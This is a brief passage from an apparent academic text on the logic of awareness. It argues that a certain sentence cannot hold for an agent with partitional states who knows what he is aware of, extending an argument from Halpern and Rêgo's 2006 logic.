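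Sentence 2 still cannot be true of someone who has the question in mind, if his possible states form a partition and he knows what he is aware of. The events are the same in every state, as the formulas were in Halpern and Rêgo's 2006 logic, so the argument that ruled out sentence 2 there applies here too.
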